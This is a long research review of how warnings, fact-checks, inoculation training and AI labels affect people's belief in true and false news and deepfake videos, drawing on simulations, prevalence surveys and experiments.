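The simulations by Ball and colleagues compare trust with a milder kind of doubt. In them, 64 agents try to find out which of two options is better. They know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the agents think it could be 49.9%. Each agent starts with a random credence that B is better. Those above 0.5 try B 64 times in each round and report the results to everyone, while the rest stay with A and produce no new evidence about B.

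Some agents are unreliable. In one version they report random results, and in another they deceptively report successes as failures and failures as successes. The honest agents know only what share of the reports is reliable, and they either trust every report fully or discount it accordingly. Suppose fully believing a report would raise an agent's credence from 0.50 to 0.60. If she knows that half of all reports are reliable and discounts this one accordingly, her credence rises to only about 0.55.

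Ball and colleagues ran each combination 500 times. The table gives the percentage of runs ending in the right consensus, leaving out the few that never reached one.

| Unreliable agents | Full trust | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | the same policy |
| Half, reporting at random | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| A quarter, deceptive | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| Half, deceptive | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| Three quarters, deceptive | 1.8% | 93.8% |

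When half the agents were deceptive, those who trusted everyone usually agreed on the wrong answer. Ignoring a high rate of deception can therefore lead to serious error, which counts against the view that general information about fakes is never a reason to doubt a particular report.

Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is typically slower than full trust at reaching the truth, but their step counts are more mixed. When three quarters of the agents reported at random, discounting was slower, and successful runs took a median of 1,315 rounds, against 847 with full trust. When half the agents were deceptive, discounting was much faster, averaging 808 rounds against 2,123. It was also faster when a quarter were deceptive. Unreliable reports slowed down everyone. With no unreliable agents, successful runs averaged 416 rounds.

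Discounting in proportion means trusting reports fully when all of them are reliable, and it still lets agents learn from each other when most are not. A blanket skeptic in this model would instead ignore other agents altogether. Because starting credences are random, about half of these skeptics would begin below 0.5 and never try option B. They would take in no evidence that could change their minds, so they would stay wrong even if everyone in the community were honest.

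Unlike people online, the agents also know the exact share of reliable reports and can test the options for themselves. They can run 64 private trials, whereas someone watching a video has no similar way to check whether a minister takes bribes.

The overall share of unreliable reports can also be misleading if some people have more influence than others. Ball and colleagues ran a second set of simulations on a network of 1,005 people, based on real emails at a European research institution, and made only the ten best-connected people deceptive. The median time for the group's average credence in the right answer to reach 0.7 rose from 1,250 rounds to 2,000. Discounting every report by the overall rate of unreliability would hardly have helped, because about 99% of the people were reliable.

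### How common fakes and falsehoods are

In the studies of news diets that Acerbi and colleagues reviewed, misinformation made up between 0.7% and 6% of the news Americans consumed online, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the UK. These rates are far lower than the half that one might conclude from Hany Farid's estimate, which CBS News reported in October 2026. If half of what people saw did make false claims, a modest preference for avoiding error would be enough to justify general doubt.

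Those older figures predate today's video generators and leave out group chats, memes and people's own posts. Most of the studies also counted everything from a source with a bad reputation as misinformation, and nothing from other sources. A common version of this method counts links to unreliable sites. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticizes it for missing falsehoods that don't come as links and for assuming that everything on an unreliable site is untrue.

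Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is more recent and checked the posts themselves. A group of fact-checking and research organizations collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. They drew samples from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, giving widely viewed posts a higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers read the sampled posts. The last column gives the point at which a warning that lowered belief in true and false posts equally would start to do more good than harm.

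| Platform | False or misleading posts | How many times worse a false belief must be |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 99 |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 12 |
| X | 10.6% | 8.4 |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 5.7 |
| TikTok | 25.0% | 3 |

The percentages count opinions and other unverifiable posts as not false. Without those posts, TikTok's share of false or misleading posts is much higher, at about 44% going by the rounded figures that Science Feedback published. A viewer with no further evidence would do better to doubt the remaining posts than to believe them if a false belief were more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed truth.

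But these rates are for contested subjects, not for everything on TikTok. The researchers chose topics at high risk of misinformation, and half their search terms were ambiguous or typical of misleading posts, such as "climate scam." The choice of terms and disagreements between fact-checkers both affect the estimates, so *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) argues that nobody should publish them without a measure of uncertainty. For TikTok, Science Feedback gives a range of 22.6% to 27.5%, which covers sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers but not the choice of search terms.

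### "AI-made," "fake" and "false" are different counts

AI-made pictures or video appeared in 24% of the false posts that Science Feedback found on TikTok, 19% of those on YouTube and 7% or less of those on the other platforms. Only about 6% of the TikTok sample was both false and visibly AI-made. A viewer who spotted every AI-made clip would still encounter three quarters of the false posts, including claims that lemon detoxifies the body.

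A great deal of AI-made content misleads nobody. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 500 posts they had collected from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They judged that AI or other software had generated or substantially altered 177 of them. But only 75 were deepfakes under the European Commission's definition, which is broader than the usual one and covers realistic images of places and events as well as people. Many of the others were illustrations, infographics or scenes that nobody would take for real.

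Even those 75 were not necessarily false or deceptive. When deciding whether a clip was a deepfake, the researchers ignored any visible notice that it was AI-made, and the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A realistic AI-made doctor who gives correct advice about sunscreen could count as a deepfake. In one video from Science Feedback's sample, an AI-made doctor, "Isabela Navarro," claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans, for which there is no solid evidence. The claim would have been just as misleading from a real doctor.

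The share of AI-made content on a site is a poor guide to how much to doubt what is posted there. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes earlier estimates that AI wrote about 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles and about 2.5% of Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024. Medium's share is about 16 times Reddit's, but that doesn't make its articles 16 times as likely to be false.

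Farid's figure of one half is more plausible as the share of content that is AI-made or altered than as the share of claims that are false. Rijsbosch and colleagues found such content in 35% of their posts, although they found a fifth of the sample by searching for terms such as "madewithai." Of the 400 posts they found with terms such as "flood" and "war," 11% were deepfakes. The true figure may be higher, because they counted only posts with clear signs of AI or editing, and the best fakes have none. The platform had put an AI label on five posts in which they saw no clear signs.

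### Why a single rate for the whole internet misleads

The answer also depends on whether one counts clips or views. Suppose a feed contains 99 genuine clips with 1,000 views each and one fake with a million. Only 1% of the clips are fake, but the fake gets 91% of the views. Farid's estimate is about widely viewed content, so it could be right even if most of the clips people post are genuine. For someone wondering about a clip in their feed, the share of views is usually the better guide.

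Even a perfect count of views would average over platforms and subjects that differ widely. In Science Feedback's samples, the rate of false posts was 25 times as high on TikTok as on LinkedIn, and health accounted for about 80% of the false posts on Instagram. A reader who applied one average rate everywhere would be too skeptical of a careful newspaper and not skeptical enough of an anonymous health account.

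Farid also distinguishes between sources. In Buhre and Quran's *On Settle In, Hany Farid and Amna Nawaz discuss spotting manipulated images*, a PBS NewsHour segment from March 2026, he argues that social media was never designed to be a reliable source of information and urges people to return to news sources they trust. He would rather wait until the next morning for an accurate report than believe something false for 12 hours.

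For the clip of the minister and his envelope, the relevant rate is the share of fakes among scandalous clips from unknown accounts, which none of these studies measured. But for a reader who accepts Blackstone's ratio, doubt is justified if more than one such clip in 11 is fake, which seems a safe assumption when anyone can make a fake in a few minutes.

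## What warnings about false news do to belief in true news

Whether a warning about false news makes beliefs more accurate depends partly on how much more it lowers belief in false items than in true ones. Researchers have run dozens of relevant experiments, mostly with headlines and short written claims rather than AI-made video. They have tested fact-checks, tips and training far more often than advice to trust nothing.

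### How people judge headlines without a warning

In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. None of these people had received a warning or training. They told true from false fairly well and leaned slightly toward doubt.

Many of the papers published only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay couldn't calculate d' and c for all of them and used two simpler measures. The first, discernment, is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), the unweighted averages were 0.60 and 0.36, a difference of 0.24. The second, skepticism bias, is the average error on true items minus the average error on false ones. Ratings of true items were 0.40 below the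 ideal score of 1, and ratings of false items were 0.36 above the ideal score of 0, so participants erred by 0.04 more on true news.

Readers in two studies can have the same discernment but tend toward opposite errors. If readers in one study accept 50% of true items and 20% of false ones, and readers in another accept 80% and 50%, discernment is 30 percentage points in both. But skepticism bias is +30 in the first study, because readers reject true news more often than they believe false news, and −30 in the second, because they do the reverse.

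To combine studies with different answer scales, Pfänder and Altay divided each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, giving a statistic called Cohen's d. Average discernment was large, at 1.12. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a true headline would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one about 79% of the time. Skepticism bias was small, at 0.32. Among the 42,074 people whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true news higher than false news on average. About 59% leaned toward doubt and 35% toward belief.

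The lean toward doubt depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question and show the headlines. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point answer scale, 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and about zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was 0.56 when headlines came with a picture and an introductory sentence, as on Facebook, and 0.23 for headlines alone.

The choice of headlines may matter even more. Fact-checkers decide which claims to examine and researchers then choose among those, so the false items may be easier to spot than a typical falsehood. Three of the papers avoided this problem by collecting headlines as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the US, were worse than average at telling true from false and leaned toward believing the headlines. People may also judge more carefully in a survey that asks about accuracy than when scrolling through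 a feed.

These results show that most people can tell true news from false to some extent, at least when the false news is the kind that fact-checkers examine. They also give reason to worry about general warnings, which may make people even more skeptical than they already tend to be, especially of news that favors the other political side. They don't establish whether people are too skeptical or too trusting in daily life.

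### Warnings, fact-checks and tips in three countries

Katherine Clayton and colleagues reported in 2020 that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Such a warning doesn't identify any article or source, so it gives readers who take it seriously no new information about which headlines to doubt.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested a wider range of messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. They showed each participant two posts on an imitation Facebook page. A control group aside, participants saw one of six kinds of post:

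- fact-checks that focused on the politician or outlet behind a false claim
- fact-checks that focused on the claim itself
- tips for spotting fake news
- tips for spotting biased news
- news coverage of misinformation
- similar coverage that also explained that misinformation is not widespread

The researchers designed the second, fourth and sixth of these hoping to avoid needless doubt. All participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false political claims. The researchers had invented the false ones, so nobody could have seen them before.

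The table shows how far average accuracy ratings fell compared with the control group, in points on the rating scale. A dash means Hoes and colleagues reported no statistically significant fall.

| Posts shown | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks focused on the source | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| Fact-checks focused on the claim | 0.37 | – | 0.29 | 0.16 |
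| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | 0.10 | – | 0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.13 |
| Coverage that adds context | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | 0.14 |

Hoes and colleagues conclude that these messages reduce belief in false claims but also reduce belief in true ones. Most of the American results fit this conclusion, but some details don't. Tips for spotting fake news, which are probably the closest of the six to a warning, didn't significantly lower belief in true claims in either country. Tips for spotting bias significantly lowered belief in true claims but not in false ones. Each group had only about 300 people, so the study may have missed some small effects. In almost all comparisons, the redesigned messages did no better than the usual kind.

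News coverage of misinformation did worst. In the US it lowered belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount, and in Poland it lowered belief in true claims only. The coverage may have reminded readers that much of what they read could be false, even though it didn't tell them to distrust everything, and they applied this to whatever they read next.

We can use the American figures to estimate how common false claims must be before each message makes beliefs more accurate overall. If one point of lost belief in a true claim is as bad as one point of belief in a false claim, coverage of misinformation makes beliefs more accurate overall only where more than about 47% of claims are false. Fact-checks that focus on the source do so once more than about 23% are false. The 23% figure is very uncertain, because these fact-checks could plausibly have lowered belief in true claims by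 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20 points, which would put the threshold between about 3% and 36%.

Coverage of false news would help Americans only if they were reading something with far more falsehoods than their usual online news. Fact-checks might help someone who gets health advice from TikTok, where false posts are much more common.

Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment by subtracting each group's ratings of false claims from its ratings of true ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment, and only in the US. In Poland, ordinary coverage of misinformation made it worse. For the other messages, the results were too uncertain to show whether it had changed. Fact-checks may do better because they give people specific information about a claim or a politician, while general coverage only gives them a reason to worry.

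None of the six messages had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong, although the estimates pointed in similar directions. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the sample's age may be one reason. Only 9% of participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the United States and Poland, and younger people may already have seen many such messages. They also mention Hong Kong's stable political opinions as a possible reason. Neither explanation has been tested, so the American and Polish results may not hold everywhere.

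In the US, the researchers questioned participants again a week later and found that all the effects, including the benefits, had disappeared. It is reassuring that two Facebook posts evidently don't turn people into lasting skeptics. But people who follow the news may see such warnings every few days, and the experiment can't show whether the effects of repeated warnings accumulate or whether people learn to ignore them.

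### Teaching people to spot manipulation

Some psychologists think training can avoid these problems by teaching people what manipulation looks like. They call their method inoculation, or "prebunking." As Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains, trainers warn people that they are about to see misleading information, then show them some together with a rebuttal. The aim is to help people recognize polarizing language, conspiratorial thinking, appeals to emotion and similar signs in material they have never seen before. Two well-known versions are the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*

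Early studies typically reported that trained people identified more misinformation, but that could happen without any improvement in discernment. Suppose players flag 70% of false items and 30% of true ones before a game, and 80% and 42% afterward. A researcher who looked only at the false items would report a success. But d', which measures how well players distinguish false items from true ones, is about 1.05 both times, so they have only become more willing to call items false. If they had flagged 80% of false items and still only 30% of true ones, d' would have risen to 1.37.

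Some large reviews have the same problem. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Both would also fall if the training made people doubt everything.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2022) therefore reanalyzed earlier studies of the two games using receiver operating characteristic curves. In most of these studies, people had rated true and fake items before and after playing, while a control group played an unrelated game. The curve plots the share of false items people flag against the share of true items they wrongly flag, at every level of strictness. Better discernment moves the whole curve toward the corner where people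 flag every false item and no true ones, whereas greater strictness only moves people along the same curve.

Where the true and fake items were comparable, playing the games led people to call more items false, whether or not they were, and made them no better at telling the two apart. Four teams separately repeated an early experiment on *Bad News*, using more true tweets than the original, and similarly found that playing the game lowered belief in true tweets as much as in false ones, or nearly as much.

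Leading supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and short videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more skeptical or more trusting in general. If this holds outside experiments, inoculation provides most of the benefit of a warning without reducing belief in true news.

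A third team, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a review of several methods. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare methods that researchers have never tested side by side. The review covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, but its main estimates use only 19,260 of them.

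The next table gives those estimates for the five methods with more than 400 participants. The last two columns apply them to the readers in Acerbi and colleagues' example, who start by accepting 60% of true items and 30% of false ones.

| Method | People who received it | Change in d' | Change in c | True items accepted afterward | False items accepted afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 64% | 27% |
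| Media literacy training | 5,015 | +0.08 | +0.11 | 57% | 25% |
| Writing letters to older people about misinformation | 1,458 | +0.05 | +0.11 | 57% | 26% |
| Reminders to think about accuracy | 1,150 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 61% | 29% |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 56% | 26% |

Media literacy training, letter writing and inoculation all made people stricter, and Sun and colleagues conclude that none improved discernment. That is too definite for media literacy, because the plausible range for the change in d' runs from just below zero to 0.16, which makes a small improvement more likely than none. Based on the figures in the table, this training would make beliefs more accurate where more than about 35% of items are false, if believing a false item is as bad as disbelieving a true one. That threshold is lower than for a warning that lowers belief in everything equally, but it is still higher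 than the share of false items in most news.

Payment was the only method that clearly improved discernment, and it didn't make people stricter about what they believed. Because it taught them nothing about the headlines, the result suggests that many people can judge news better than they usually do but don't make the effort. Paying the public to read carefully isn't practical, but the result weakens the argument that people need to become more suspicious before they can become more accurate.

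Sun and colleagues also report that discernment improved three to four weeks after training. Their supplementary results seem to show that the control groups improved too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training. Over four weeks, people who had received inoculation gained about 0.22 less in d' than the controls. Practice with the test or a different set of headlines might explain the general improvement.

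### Why the analyses disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which experiments each team included. According to Stafford, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed eight studies of two games. Simchon and colleagues analyzed 33 experiments, including some that used videos. A video that teaches people one trick might work better than a game that teaches several. Sun and colleagues had only 729 inoculated people in their main analysis. Their plausible range for the effect on d' runs from −0.13 to 0.14, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

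The test items may matter more. Suppose the false items in an experiment are full of outrage and conspiracy theories, while the true ones are dry news reports. Someone who has learned to distrust outrage will do better on this test. But plenty of true reports are upsetting, and a careful liar can write calmly. This training would also be little help in judging a video of a minister accepting an envelope, which contains no conspiratorial language. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no benefit when the true and false items were comparable, as one would expect if differences in style made some tests easier to pass.

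In some inoculation studies, people rate how manipulative a post is rather than how accurate it is. A charity appeal may use a heartbreaking photograph to raise money for victims of a real famine. A reader could reasonably call it manipulative even though every word is true, so better scores on manipulation don't always mean more accurate beliefs.

The statistical method can change the result even when the answers are the same. To calculate d' and c, researchers often reduce ratings to "true" or "false," so they must decide how to treat a 4 on a seven-point scale. Sun and colleagues treated such answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them. In total, they lost about 28% of participants to missing data. When they repeated the analysis using only scales without a midpoint, no inoculated people remained. Their estimate for inoculation therefore comes entirely from studies that used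 scales with a midpoint, where unsure people were most likely to be excluded. The receiver operating characteristic method avoids this problem because it can use every point on the scale.

The favorable analysis comes from researchers who helped develop inoculation, and it uses only their own group's experiments. Stafford, a psychologist, praises them for registering their plans in advance and publishing their data and code. But if the experiments share a flaw, such as unrealistic false items, adding more experiments like them won't remove it. He compares this to collecting anecdotes, where a hundred are no more convincing than one. He still became somewhat more confident that inoculation works.

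Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues as independent support for the critics. Hoes and colleagues did show that doubt can spread to true claims, but they tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage rather than inoculation. The four repetitions of the *Bad News* experiment are better evidence, because they tested the same game with new participants. The evidence suggests that inoculation can help people recognize the styles of manipulation it teaches. It is much less certain that inoculation helps them tell true news from false when style does not distinguish the two.

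An analysis by people outside the inoculation group could help settle the matter. Pfänder and Altay have planned one in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), which they registered publicly before analyzing any data. They will use individual participants' answers to calculate the change in d' and c for each experiment, then combine the results. They too will leave out midpoint answers, so their method won't resolve that problem.

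By June 2025, Pfänder and Altay had assembled 13 experiments from seven papers, with about 18,650 participants. They said it was not yet clear whether the methods tested improve discernment or just make people more skeptical. They do not appear to have published full results since. None of the experiments tested an inoculation game, and nearly two thirds of the participants came from a single paper on media literacy. The set includes Clayton and colleagues' experiment, but apparently only the part in which people saw "false" labels on particular headlines, without the general warning.

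### How far this applies to "trust nothing" advice

None of the six messages that Hoes and colleagues tested told people to trust nothing, and the main training methods don't seem to either. The general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested comes closest, and it lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Stronger advice would probably do the same, because telling people to doubt everything doesn't help them decide which items are false. It should therefore raise c and leave d' roughly unchanged.

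Reminders to think about accuracy improved d' by only about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Unlike the advice to trust nothing, they also did not change response bias. The advice might still work as payment does, by making people think harder, but the reminders are a more direct way of doing this.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Blunt advice might cause much more doubt than two Facebook posts, or people might dismiss it as an exaggeration. Someone who hears this advice from friends, columnists and the head of Instagram for several years might change their habits in ways a one-week experiment would not detect. People may also react differently to a warning about AI-made video than to one about false headlines.

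Most of these experiments also require an immediate rating, which puts skeptics who wait for confirmation at a disadvantage. A participant who would have looked for a second source must still answer, and a low rating for a true headline counts as an error even if she would have believed it ten minutes later. A fairer test would let people look things up and measure what they believe the next day. It would also need to record how many true stories they never checked.

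## What warnings and labels about AI-made content do

Researchers have also tested warnings about AI-made video and pictures. These can carry three different messages:

- Deepfakes exist, so any video might be one.
- AI made this particular item.
- This particular item is false.

A general warning is closer than an AI label or a "false" label to the advice to trust nothing. An AI label describes how an item was made, and only a "false" label indicates whether to believe it.

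### General warnings that deepfakes exist

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in the US in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording, and the rest saw a deepfake with a swapped face. Half of each group also read a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said.

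Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning made them more suspicious of both versions, raising the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between the increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the versions apart.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched genuine footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought this clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered, by 14 percentage points, the share who correctly said that he had once supported access to abortion.

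The effects on suspicion were small to medium by the usual standards of psychology. If wrongly suspecting a real video does as much harm as rightly suspecting a fake one does good, the first experiment's figures imply that the warning makes beliefs more accurate only where more than about 59% of videos are fake. Nobody knows how long the effects last, because participants answered soon after reading a warning placed directly above the clip. The effects that Hoes and colleagues found for messages about false news had disappeared a week later.

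Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) obtained results more favorable to general warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In April 2023, they showed Americans a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor and others a face-swapped deepfake. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning "impossible to say."

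| What participants read first | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real recording |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| A warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| A warning that this video was a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

The general warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the real recording. If these figures hold, the warning would make beliefs more accurate when more than about a third of such videos were fake. But each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The warning had no measurable effect on whether people thought the video was a deepfake. They seem to have relied less on the confession without deciding it was fake. Clark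 and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether because they fear such warnings could make people cynical about genuine video.

Ternovski and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick as showing that deepfakes tend to leave viewers unsure, and that there was no evidence that people believed what the fake video showed. Clark and Lewandowsky cite the same experiment as evidence that educational warnings about deepfakes can increase distrust of news on social media.

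These deepfakes were all face swaps made before the current video generators. Better fakes have fewer flaws for viewers to find, so a general warning is now even less likely to help viewers spot them.

More specific help can work better. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, including lists of common signs of fakery and practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in the real ones. People may need to repeat such training as generators improve and the old signs disappear.

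### What an "AI-generated" label does

AI labels seem to lower belief a little, even in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. Readers apparently assumed that AI had produced the story without human help.

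*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence crediting the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no measurable effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation.

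Half the participants had first read a short, neutral explanation that AI can produce human-like writing and that news organizations had started using it. On its own, this explanation didn't make them see the article as less accurate or worry more about misinformation. So general information about AI doesn't always cause general doubt, at least if it leaves out deception. The explanation also weakened the label's effect. The published figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. AI is much more familiar now, so the label's effect may have shrunk since 2024.

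The effects are also modest for pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. At 0.14, the average person who saw the "AI-Generated" label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who didn't.

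The "AI-Generated" label had no measurable effect on people's willingness to share the post, whereas the "False" and "Manipulated" labels reduced it. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants did an unrelated task before rating the claims, so the effects last through a short distraction, but Wittenberg and colleagues did not test whether they last for days.

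Every image in these experiments was misleading, so lower belief was an improvement. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test AI labels on honest images. If the labels also lower belief in honest images, they will make some of people's beliefs less accurate.

### Why "made with AI" and "misleading" are different messages

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels about how an item was made from labels about the harm it might do. A platform that wants users to know how content was made should label every AI-made item, including harmless ones. If it wants to stop people believing and spreading falsehoods, it should label misleading items, whether or not they were made with AI. An old photograph of empty supermarket shelves, reposted as if it were taken today, needs a warning but not an AI label.

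Participants partly understood this distinction. They said they learned more about how the image was made from AI labels than from accuracy labels. But they also said every label, including "AI-Generated," helped them at least somewhat in judging whether the content was true.

An AI label can be a poor sign that a post is false. In Science Feedback's TikTok sample, about 25 in 100 posts were false or misleading, including about 6 that were visibly AI-made. Suppose that 20 of the other 75 posts (an invented figure) were also AI-made. A perfect labeling system would then label 26 posts, of which 6, or 23%, would be false or misleading. Of the 74 unlabeled posts, 19, or 26%, would be false or misleading, so a reader who trusted unlabeled posts more would be favoring the slightly less reliable group.

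An AI label matters more when an item's value as evidence depends on its being a recording. A clip of a minister accepting an envelope of cash is hardly evidence that he did so if AI generated it. An AI-drawn chart of his department's spending may still have accurate numbers, and the reader should check where they came from.

Labels may also affect how people judge items without them. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people might take a missing AI label as a sign that an image is authentic, which would be a mistake when many AI-made images escape detection. Other studies have found that labels and warnings can instead reduce trust in nearby genuine material. It isn't clear which effect is stronger in an ordinary feed.

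### When people know that a confession is fake

A viewer who knows that a video is fake should, in principle, ignore what it seems to show. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether people do this.

In the first, 75 Americans read that the John Carter video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" and then watched the deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 for 100 people who saw the version with the incriminating words covered. In their written explanations, 53% of those who had read the warning relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. Among the 52 who said they thought the video was a deepfake, 54% did.

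In the second experiment (see the table above), the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points compared with the control group when it came without a warning. With a specific warning, it still raised them by 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

The third experiment, in September 2024, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. Of the British participants who saw it without a warning, 88% believed the confession because of the video. A specific warning reduced this to 56%. Half of the 30 people who read the warning and thought the video was a deepfake still relied on the video.

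Viewers' uncertainty may partly explain these results. The people who "knew" the video was fake apparently included some who had only answered "maybe yes," and an unsure viewer can reasonably give a video some weight. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of Carter's guilt at 10% without the video and at 95% if the confession were genuine. If they are 80% sure the video is fake, they should put his guilt at 27% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10%). But a viewer who is certain the video is fake has no such justification for using it as evidence.

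Participants may also have treated the experiment like a film, in which a character who confesses is guilty even though an actor is speaking. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written answers suggested it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) replicated the main finding with much larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most of them then watched an AI-made witness name a local politician as the driver. Warning viewers that the video was a deepfake and so "likely to be false" reduced their belief in the politician's guilt, but they still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who hadn't seen the video did.

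In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. When people heard the unflattering introduction and read the warning, the video still had about half the influence it had with the doctor introduction and no warning. People who read the warning also considered the voiceover less reliable, so their doubt extended beyond the video itself.

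Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction can leave a gap in people's understanding of an event. The warning gave participants a reason to doubt the witness but no other possible driver, so some may have continued to rely on the accusation. If this is right, a correction should work better when it explains what happened, though these experiments didn't test that.

A false warning can also mislead people. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the real recording of Carter was a deepfake, people leaned toward believing the warning, and their guilt ratings fell from 2.18 to 1.29. In another experiment, Michael Hameleers and Franziska Marquart found that accusations of misinformation or disinformation made an authentic political video less credible, and that the effect lasted three days. The accusations did not change people's views on the policy discussed in the video.

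### Fakes that viewers disbelieve can still damage a politician

Doubting a video may do even less to protect the reputation of the person in it. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, studied more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), some Americans saw a deepfake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the people who had attacked the US Capitol, and some Dutch participants saw one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to attack immigrants.

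Viewers found both deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Seeing the video twice increased the damage in the US, but didn't make the video more believable.

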